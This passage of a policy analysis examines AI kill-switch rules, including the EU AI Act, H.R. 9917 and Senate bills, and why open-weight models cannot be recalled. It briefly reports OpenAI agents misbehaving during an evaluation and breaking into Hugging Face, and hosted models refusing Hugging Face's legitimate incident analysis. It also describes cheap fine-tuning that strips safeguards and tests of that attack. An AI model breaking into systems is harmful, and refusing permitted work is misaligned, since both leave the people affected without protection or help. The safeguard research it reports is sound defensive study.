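The EU's AI Act separates the ability to stop a system from the authority to order a stop. Article 14 requires makers of high-risk systems to include a stop button. Whether a system is high-risk depends mainly on its use, such as screening job applicants or controlling critical infrastructure, and not on its training cost. The button stops one system in one workplace, while the model behind it remains available to everyone else. The rules were due to apply from August 2026, but EU lawmakers agreed to postpone them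 to December 2027 for most high-risk uses and to August 2028 for AI built into regulated products.

Article 93 is closer to the order in H.R. 9917. It lets the European Commission ask the provider of a general-purpose model to restrict the model, withdraw it from the EU market or recall it. If an evaluation has raised serious and substantiated concern about a risk, the Commission can also require the provider to reduce that risk without waiting for an incident. The Commission's enforcement powers over these models took effect in August 2026.

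A provider that does not comply with an Article 93 request can face a fine of up to 3 percent of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with $50 billion in turnover, 3 percent is $1.5 billion. The American fine, which grows with the length of the violation, would reach that amount after 75 days at its maximum rate. Neither article requires the provider of a general-purpose model to show in advance that it can withdraw the model quickly.

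### The bill in Congress

In September, Senator John Kennedy, a Louisiana Republican, proposed the AI Emergency Button Act, which would have required advanced AI models sold in the United States to have a kill switch but let companies decide when to use it. This would have avoided the dispute over government power, but it relied on the judgment of companies such as OpenAI, whose staff let a test continue for three weeks after an alert.

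On September 16 Kennedy asked the Senate to advance the bill by unanimous consent, a shortcut that any senator can block. Rand Paul, a Kentucky Republican, blocked it. The Express Tribune's *US Senate blocks AI ‘kill switch’ bill amid debate over superintelligence risks* (2026) reports Paul's objection that an open-ended mandate could affect search engines and medical software. He asked whether doctors would have to build a kill switch into software that analyzes prescriptions, and proposed a bipartisan committee to study the risks of superintelligent AI. Kennedy refused, saying another study could cause more delay.

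The thresholds in H.R. 9917 address part of Paul's objection, because few medical products would earn $500 million a year from a model that cost more than $100 million to train. But a prescription tool built on a frontier model would stop working if DHS ordered that model shut down and the tool had no substitute model. Paul's objection is little evidence of how the whole Senate would have voted.

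Other Senate efforts stalled too. Stan (2026), in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, describes talks among Republicans John Thune and Ted Cruz and Democrat Amy Klobuchar on a bill that would have overridden state AI laws and let the government block a model's release, subject to challenge in federal court. Everett and Gold (2026), in *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate*, report that bipartisan talks on AI safety had stalled by September 29. A Republican objection then blocked a separate safety bill from Senator Mark Warner, a Virginia Democrat (Belmore (2026), *Warner vows to keep pushing AI safety bill after Republican objection*). Two weeks earlier Warner had predicted that Congress would not act without a crisis: "We never do anything until we have a holy heck moment" (quoted by Stanciuc (2026), in *Sen. John Kennedy will introduce an AI kill switch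 bill on Wednesday*).

In late November, H.R. 9917 was still in the House Homeland Security Committee. Lieu wanted Congress to pass it in the lame-duck session, the weeks between the November election and the start of the new Congress on January 3, 2027. If it did not pass by then, the sponsors would have to reintroduce it.

The bill's prospects in the House may be better next year, when Democrats will control the chamber. They have elected Lieu chair of their caucus, the party's fourth-highest post there. Saxena (2026), in *Incoming Caucus Chair Ted Lieu Readies AI Safety Bill, Pushes Kill Switch*, reports that on December 1 Lieu also promised a bill on AI testing and disclosure before the end of the year. It would set minimum federal standards that states could strengthen. H.R. 9917 does not expressly override state law either, so California could still adopt the compulsory shutdown demonstration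 that the federal bill lacks. As introduced, a rival House bill, the FRONTIER Act, would have barred states from adding obligations on outside audits and incident reporting. According to a summary that one of its sponsors published in November, the bill would let more protective state laws stand.

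## Shutdown requirements and open-weight models

A developer cannot shut down copies of its model that other people have downloaded, and SB 1047 and H.R. 9917 largely do not cover those copies. This gap matters more as open-weight models catch up with hosted ones. In July 2026, the UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests models, estimated that open-weight models were four to seven months behind, according to *Knives Are Out for Open-Weight AI Models* (Uren, 2026). Lawmakers who want some control over open-weight models need substitutes for shutdown, such as checks before release, safeguards that survive retraining, duties on companies that host models, and controls built into chips.

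### Why a publisher cannot recall weights

Weights are ordinary computer files, and a copy is identical to the original. Anyone with suitable chips can run a copy using free software, without an account or an internet connection. The publisher usually does not know who has a copy and cannot send it a command.

A publisher could distribute the weights with a program that, like Apple's Activation Lock, checks with a server for permission before it starts. But other programs can load the same weights, so the check would restrict only users who chose to keep it.

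Asking people to delete their copies of an open-weight model would achieve little. If 100,000 people had downloaded the model and 99.9 percent of them deleted it on request, 100 copies would remain, and any of their owners could put the files back online. By contrast, a provider that has stopped a hosted model on all but two of its servers is nearly finished, because it controls those two as well.

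Limiting who may download the weights is also unreliable. In February 2023 Meta offered the weights of its LLaMA model only to approved researchers, and within about a week someone had posted them publicly. *Beyond the Binary* (2026) concludes that current governance frameworks are not equipped for models that nobody can recall and whose safeguards users can bypass.

### What the two bills say about downloaded copies

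SB 1047's final text defined a full shutdown to cover only copies the developer controlled. A company running a downloaded copy would usually have had no shutdown duty, because the bill defined a developer as someone who trains a covered model or who retrains an existing one at a cost of more than $10 million. A bank that served an unmodified copy to millions of customers would not have been a developer, and if it owned its computers, nobody would have had a legal duty to be able to shut down that copy.

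H.R. 9917 starts from the company that runs a model, not the one that trained it. The U.S. House of Representatives text covers a company only if it meets three conditions:

1. It operates a covered technology, or a system that incorporates one.
2. It makes the technology available to others through "a programmatic interface, hosted service, or other similar mechanism".
3. With its affiliates, it earned at least $500 million from the technology in the previous calendar year.

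A company that only publishes weights may meet the first condition, since it presumably runs the model during its own tests. The second condition is the main obstacle. A programmatic interface or hosted service keeps the model on the provider's computers, whereas a download gives the user a copy. Courts usually read a general phrase at the end of a list in light of the specific items before it, so a download page is probably not a "similar mechanism". A free download also earns nothing directly, although a publisher might charge large companies for a license.

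Applied to the companies that handle open-weight models, the conditions give these results:

| Company | Offers hosted access? | $500 million from the model? | Covered? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Publisher that only releases weights | No | Unlikely | Apparently not |
| Publisher that also sells hosted access | Yes | Possible | Yes, with enough revenue |
| Cloud company selling access to another company's open-weight model | Yes | Possible | Yes, with enough revenue |
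| Company using the model to answer its own customers | Arguably | Unlikely, since it sells something else | Probably not |
| Website that only stores the files | No | Unlikely | Apparently not |

The bill's $100 million computing threshold could exempt even the companies marked "yes", because some capable open-weight models may have cost much less. In late 2024 the Chinese company DeepSeek estimated that the final training run of its V3 model cost about $5.6 million, not counting earlier research.

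In an August 2026 interview posted by his office, Representative Ted Lieu confirmed that the bill as written would not affect open-weight models. He called them "a difficult problem" because people can change a model however they want after downloading it. He left open whether open-weight models might later "be part of the alert system".

His account is clearest for companies that only publish weights. A company that both publishes and hosts a model would have to be able to "shut down such technology", and unlike SB 1047, the bill doesn't limit this requirement to copies the company controls. Read literally, the requirement covers downloaded copies, which no company can shut down. A court would probably reject a reading that demands the impossible, but a cautious company might stop publishing weights to avoid the legal uncertainty. Congress could remove that uncertainty by adding SB 1047's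 limit.

CISA could also change who is covered. When it updates the definitions each year, it has to consider how companies make a model's weights available. It could use this factor to cover publishers or expressly exclude them. But the bill itself fixes the four required capabilities, and no publisher could use them on downloaded copies. Covering publishers would therefore in effect ban them from releasing the weights of covered models.

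The EU's power to order a recall has the same problem. The publisher of an open-weight model could take down its own download page and ask users to delete their copies, but could do little more.

### Checks before release

If nobody can stop a model after its release, the developer last has full control when deciding whether to publish it. SB 1047 would have regulated that decision by prohibiting a developer from releasing a covered model if there was an unreasonable risk that the model or a derivative would cause or materially enable critical harm. According to the *SB 1047 Section-By-Section Summary*, the developer's tests would have had to account for the possibility that someone would modify the model to make it more dangerous.

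Tests before release have to be much stronger for open weights than for a hosted model, because a mistake lasts longer. Let q be the chance that a model turns out to be dangerous, h the harm it would then cause each month, and t the number of months the harm continues. The expected harm is

q × h × t.

Suppose q is 2 percent and h is $50 million a month. If the provider of a hosted model notices the danger and stops the model after one month, the expected harm is $1 million. If the weights are public and stay useful to criminals for two years, the expected harm is $24 million. To bring that down to $1 million, the tests would have to reduce q to about 0.08 percent, and a developer would find it very hard to demonstrate a risk that small.

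This calculation assumes that criminals have no equally good alternative. Bengio and colleagues define marginal risk as the risk a release adds to the risk from existing models and other technologies. If a similar model is already available for download, publishing another may add little. This argument is reasonable for any single release, but every publisher can make it by pointing to the previous one. The best available open-weight model can then become steadily more dangerous through a series of releases that each add little risk.

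A publisher can also release a model in stages, offering hosted access first and the weights later, so that it can withdraw the model before the weights are out if early users discover something alarming. Uren reports that Moonshot AI, a Chinese company, launched its Kimi K3 model in mid-July 2026 and promised the weights for July 27, though the delay was not necessarily for safety reasons. A gap of less than two weeks may be too short, since OpenAI took almost two months that summer to stop the evaluation after the first signs of its agents' misbehavior.

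### Safeguards that survive retraining

Developers usually train a model to refuse dangerous requests, but someone who has the weights can train it further until it no longer refuses. In a November 2026 report on Chinese models, the House Homeland Security Committee and House Select Committee on China (2026) put the cost of removing the safeguards from one leading open-weight model at a few thousand dollars of computing. Uren cites research from May 2026 that found that removal is quick.

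One alternative is to keep the model from learning the dangerous material. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues tested this in *Deep Ignorance* (2025) with knowledge related to biological weapons. They searched the training documents for suspicious keywords, then used a small classifier to choose which documents with at least two matches to remove. The filtering used less than 1 percent of the computing needed for training. A stricter version skipped the classifier and removed every document with enough keywords, or 8 to 9 percent of the total.

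The researchers trained several models from scratch, each with 6.9 billion weights, and compared them with an unfiltered model and with models that had received safeguards after training. They measured dangerous knowledge indirectly, with biology questions that are relevant to weapons but harmless in themselves. On the original multiple-choice test, always choosing the longest answer scored 46 percent, compared with 25 percent for random guessing, so they left out questions that other models could answer from the choices alone.

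| Test | Filtered training data | Safeguards added after training |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary questions | Little dangerous knowledge, general ability intact | Similar |
| Retraining on unrelated text | No loss of protection | Protection soon failed |
| Hostile retraining | Substantial resistance for up to 10,000 steps | Protection failed far sooner |
| A document containing the answer | Model could use it | Model mostly could not |
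| Several attacks combined | Protection failed | Protection failed |

The second row matters because businesses often retrain open-weight models for innocent purposes and could remove a safeguard by accident. The filtered models resisted hostile retraining more than ten times as long as the alternatives. Each attack used about 300 million tokens (words or pieces of words).

The attack was still cheap, taking about 17 hours on two Nvidia H200 chips, or roughly $136 if each chip rents for $4 an hour. A criminal group or a government could spend thousands of times as much. Retraining a larger model costs more, so the experiment does not show the cost of restoring the missing knowledge in a frontier model.

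Filtering training data probably works better for some dangers than others. Much of what a model needs to know about biological weapons is in specialized documents that a filter can find. Hacking draws heavily on ordinary programming skill, so a filter that removed it would probably make the model a worse programmer. Filtering has to happen before training, so it cannot repair a model that is already public. It also doesn't give anyone the ability to stop a copy, but it limits what every copy can do because the protection is part of the weights.

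### Duties on cloud hosts

Many users of open-weight models rent their computers, so a government could also regulate the companies that rent them out. According to Bot Mutiny's summary, *Airbnb, DoorDash, Cursor Use Chinese AI, House Says* (2026), Airbnb runs its own versions of Qwen, a family of open-weight models from the Chinese company Alibaba, on an American provider's infrastructure. One assistant built on them handles about 80,000 interactions a day with guests and hosts. Airbnb had no commercial agreement with a Chinese developer. Alibaba therefore has no obvious way to stop these copies, but the American provider could cut off the machines.

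A law could require hosts to know which models they serve and to be able to stop each one. This would work best where the host loads the model itself and sells access to it. If a customer only rents machines from the host, the host may not know what software is running on them and would have to inspect the customer's work to find out. Many customers pay for privacy and would object.

SB 1047's duty on computing cluster operators would not have covered most of these customers, because it applied only to those using enough computing to train a covered model. Running a finished model takes far less computing than training one. Many large open-weight models fit on one server with eight advanced chips. If each chip performs 10^15 operations per second, that server would need about 400 years to reach the bill's threshold of 10^26 operations. A threshold low enough to include such servers would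 also subject universities and small businesses to identity checks.

Legal duties on hosting companies would be most useful against a fault in a widely used model. Suppose researchers found that a popular model leaked its users' passwords. Most businesses would want to stop using it, and a few large hosts could cut it off quickly. The duties would be less useful against an attacker, who would move to a foreign host or buy a server if they expected to be cut off.

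### Duties on model repositories

Most people get open weights from a repository such as Hugging Face. A law could require repositories to remove a dangerous model when the authorities notify them, and to block new uploads of it.

A repository can easily recognize exact copies of a banned model. It can compute a hash of each uploaded file, a short code that depends on the file's whole contents, and compare it with the hashes of banned files. But changing a single weight changes the hash, so this method misses derivatives. The House committees note that people can adapt a model, rename it and build it into other products without disclosing where it came from. A repository could test how similar an uploaded model is to a banned one, but this would take more work and would sometimes block the wrong model.

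Removal would probably come too late to contain a popular model, since thousands of people might download it on the first day. It would still keep a repository from promoting the model in its search results. Congress might have to make removal an express legal duty, because the immunity that protected eBay from liability for its sellers' defeat devices could also protect a website that only hosts other people's files.

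### Inventories and the House committees' report

Removing a model from a product requires knowing that the model is there. The Republican chairs of the two House committees made this a central concern of their November 2026 report and compared Chinese models to network equipment from Huawei and ZTE. Another House committee warned about that equipment in 2012, but small and rural carriers kept buying it because it was cheap and worked. Congress later had to fund a $5 billion program to remove and replace it.

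The committees argue that models will be harder to find than equipment, because copies and derivatives can end up inside other products. Their 12 recommendations include an "AI bill of materials" (a list of the models and other AI components in a product) and a ban on Chinese models in federal contract work and sensitive infrastructure (Smalley, 2026, *US companies' use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke*).

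A bill of materials would make something like a product recall possible. If a model turned out to be dangerous, an agency could find out which of its systems contained the model and order their operators to replace it. The list would be accurate only if suppliers were honest and knew what their own suppliers had used. The list would not stop people from using the model to commit crimes.

The comparison with Huawei is weaker when it comes to dependence. The committees themselves estimate that replacing a model can take months, whereas removing the network equipment took years. Neither Alibaba nor the Chinese government can switch off a copy that Airbnb has already downloaded, although they could stop publishing new versions. The report calls its case studies of Airbnb, DoorDash and Anysphere, which makes the coding tool Cursor, "illustrative, not exhaustive", so they cannot show how many American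 companies use Chinese models.

### Controls in chips

The largest models need advanced chips, which only a few companies design. A control built into these chips could in principle stop a model running on a private server that no cloud company or repository can reach.

Congress has considered a much more modest control. The Chip Security Act, introduced in May 2025, would require advanced chips to have a way of verifying their location before companies could export them. The bill aims to catch smuggling to countries such as China. A chip's location does not reveal what it is running, and the bill as introduced did not require a remote off switch.

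In August 2025, Nvidia, the leading maker of AI chips, objected to building kill switches into hardware, arguing that they would be a permanent weakness that hackers and hostile governments could exploit. It also rejected the comparison with remote locks on phones, because a phone's owner chooses to use the lock and controls it. Nvidia also had a commercial reason to object. Chinese regulators had summoned it days earlier over suspected back doors in a chip it sold in China, and customers may avoid hardware that a foreign government can disable.

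The security objection is strong against a remote shutdown switch, since someone who stole the right key might disable thousands of data centers at once, but it is weaker against a location check that cannot turn the chip off.

A switch in the chip would also be a crude way to stop a particular model. The chip has no built-in way to identify which model it is running, so switching it off would stop everything else running on it too. Millions of chips without such a switch are already in use and would keep working for years. Barnett and colleagues found in 2025 that controls of this kind had no working prototypes.

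### The case for open weights

Even the chairs of the House committees accept that companies have good reasons to use open-weight models, acknowledging in a letter that Chinese models can offer competitive capabilities, lower costs and more customization (House Select Committee on China, *House Committees Investigate DoorDash's Use of Chinese AI*, 2026). The chairs also looked into whether American companies have to choose between expensive American models and cheap Chinese ones (House Select Committee on China, *Joint Investigation Report*, 2026).

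One proposed remedy for dependence on Chinese models is for American companies to release more open weights. The Star's *Congress advances new bill to give US edge in open-source AI race* (2026) describes legislation to promote American open-source models and publicize the risks of Chinese ones. Such a policy might reduce dependence on China, but it would also increase the number of capable models that nobody can shut down.

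Companies that sell hosted models have a commercial interest in restrictions on open-weight models. Uren cites a source close to the Trump administration who told Axios that leading AI companies or their allies lobby for a ban every three to five months. Their safety arguments may still be right, but their commercial interest is a reason to look for independent evidence.

Open weights also make some safety research possible. O'Brien and colleagues published their models so that others could examine how filtering changes them and try to defeat the filtering. Outsiders cannot retrain a hosted model unless the provider lets them.

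Another advantage of open-weight models is that nobody can take away a downloaded copy. When OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, Hugging Face tried to analyze the attack with hosted frontier models. The models' safeguards blocked the work because the providers could not tell whether Hugging Face was the victim or an attacker. Hugging Face then ran GLM 5.2, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai, on its own hardware. Uren reports that Hugging Face analyzed more than 17,000 recorded events in hours instead of days, and that no sensitive data had to leave the company.

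The withdrawal of Anthropic's models a month earlier showed how much users of hosted models depend on one company and its government. Rasser (2026) discusses the withdrawal in *America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down*. A hospital or security team that had downloaded a substitute model could have kept working. Publishing weights therefore protects users from mistaken shutdowns, but it also prevents justified ones.

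Restrictions on American publishers would also have little effect on foreign ones. Transformer's *Mythos and Fable can make us all safer* points out that an export control works only on something in one place. In the week of the June order, Moonshot published Kimi K2.7-Code, and Z.ai released GLM-5.2 days later. The order could not restrict either model, though neither had necessarily caught up with Anthropic's best.

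By September the difference was smaller. The House committees cite an American developer's finding that Z.ai's newest open-weight model could build complete cyberattack tools about as well as Anthropic's Mythos Preview, which had been judged too dangerous for general release five months earlier. An American law could stop U.S. companies from hosting the Chinese model, but it could not make Z.ai withdraw it. China's government could restrict future releases, and Uren reports that it was considering export controls on AI, including open-weight models. Such restrictions would not affect copies already in circulation.

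The same freedom helps criminals. The House committees describe breaches at several of South Korea's largest banks in late September and early October 2026. According to public reports, the attacker used an open-source hacking tool powered by a DeepSeek model. It is unclear how much the model contributed, but if the attacker ran it on private machines, no provider could have cut off access.

### The closest historical case

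The closest parallel to open-weight models among the six earlier mandates is emission controls on diesel trucks, which some owners remove. Someone who has downloaded a model likewise has full control of it, benefits from removing its safeguards and is unlikely to meet an inspector. In the condition G > p × F, the chance of being caught, p, is close to zero for a person running a model at home. Regulators in both cases therefore have to focus on the few companies that supply large numbers of users.

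Open-weight models differ from delete tunes, the software used to disable trucks' emissions controls, in how easily they can be copied. A delete tune was usually locked to one truck, so each additional owner who wanted to tamper had to buy another, and EPA could prevent those sales by stopping a manufacturer. With an open-weight model, one person can remove the safeguards and give the result to everyone else for free. Closing down the original publisher would not prevent this.

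Partial enforcement may also prevent less of the harm from dangerous models than from pollution. If EPA kept 90 percent of owners from tampering, it would prevent about 90 percent of the extra pollution, but a single user of a dangerous model may be enough to cause a disaster. Suppose 20 groups want to use one for a major attack, and controls on hosts, repositories and chips give each group an independent 90 percent chance of being stopped. The chance that at least one group gets past the controls is 1 − 0.9^20, or about 88 percent.
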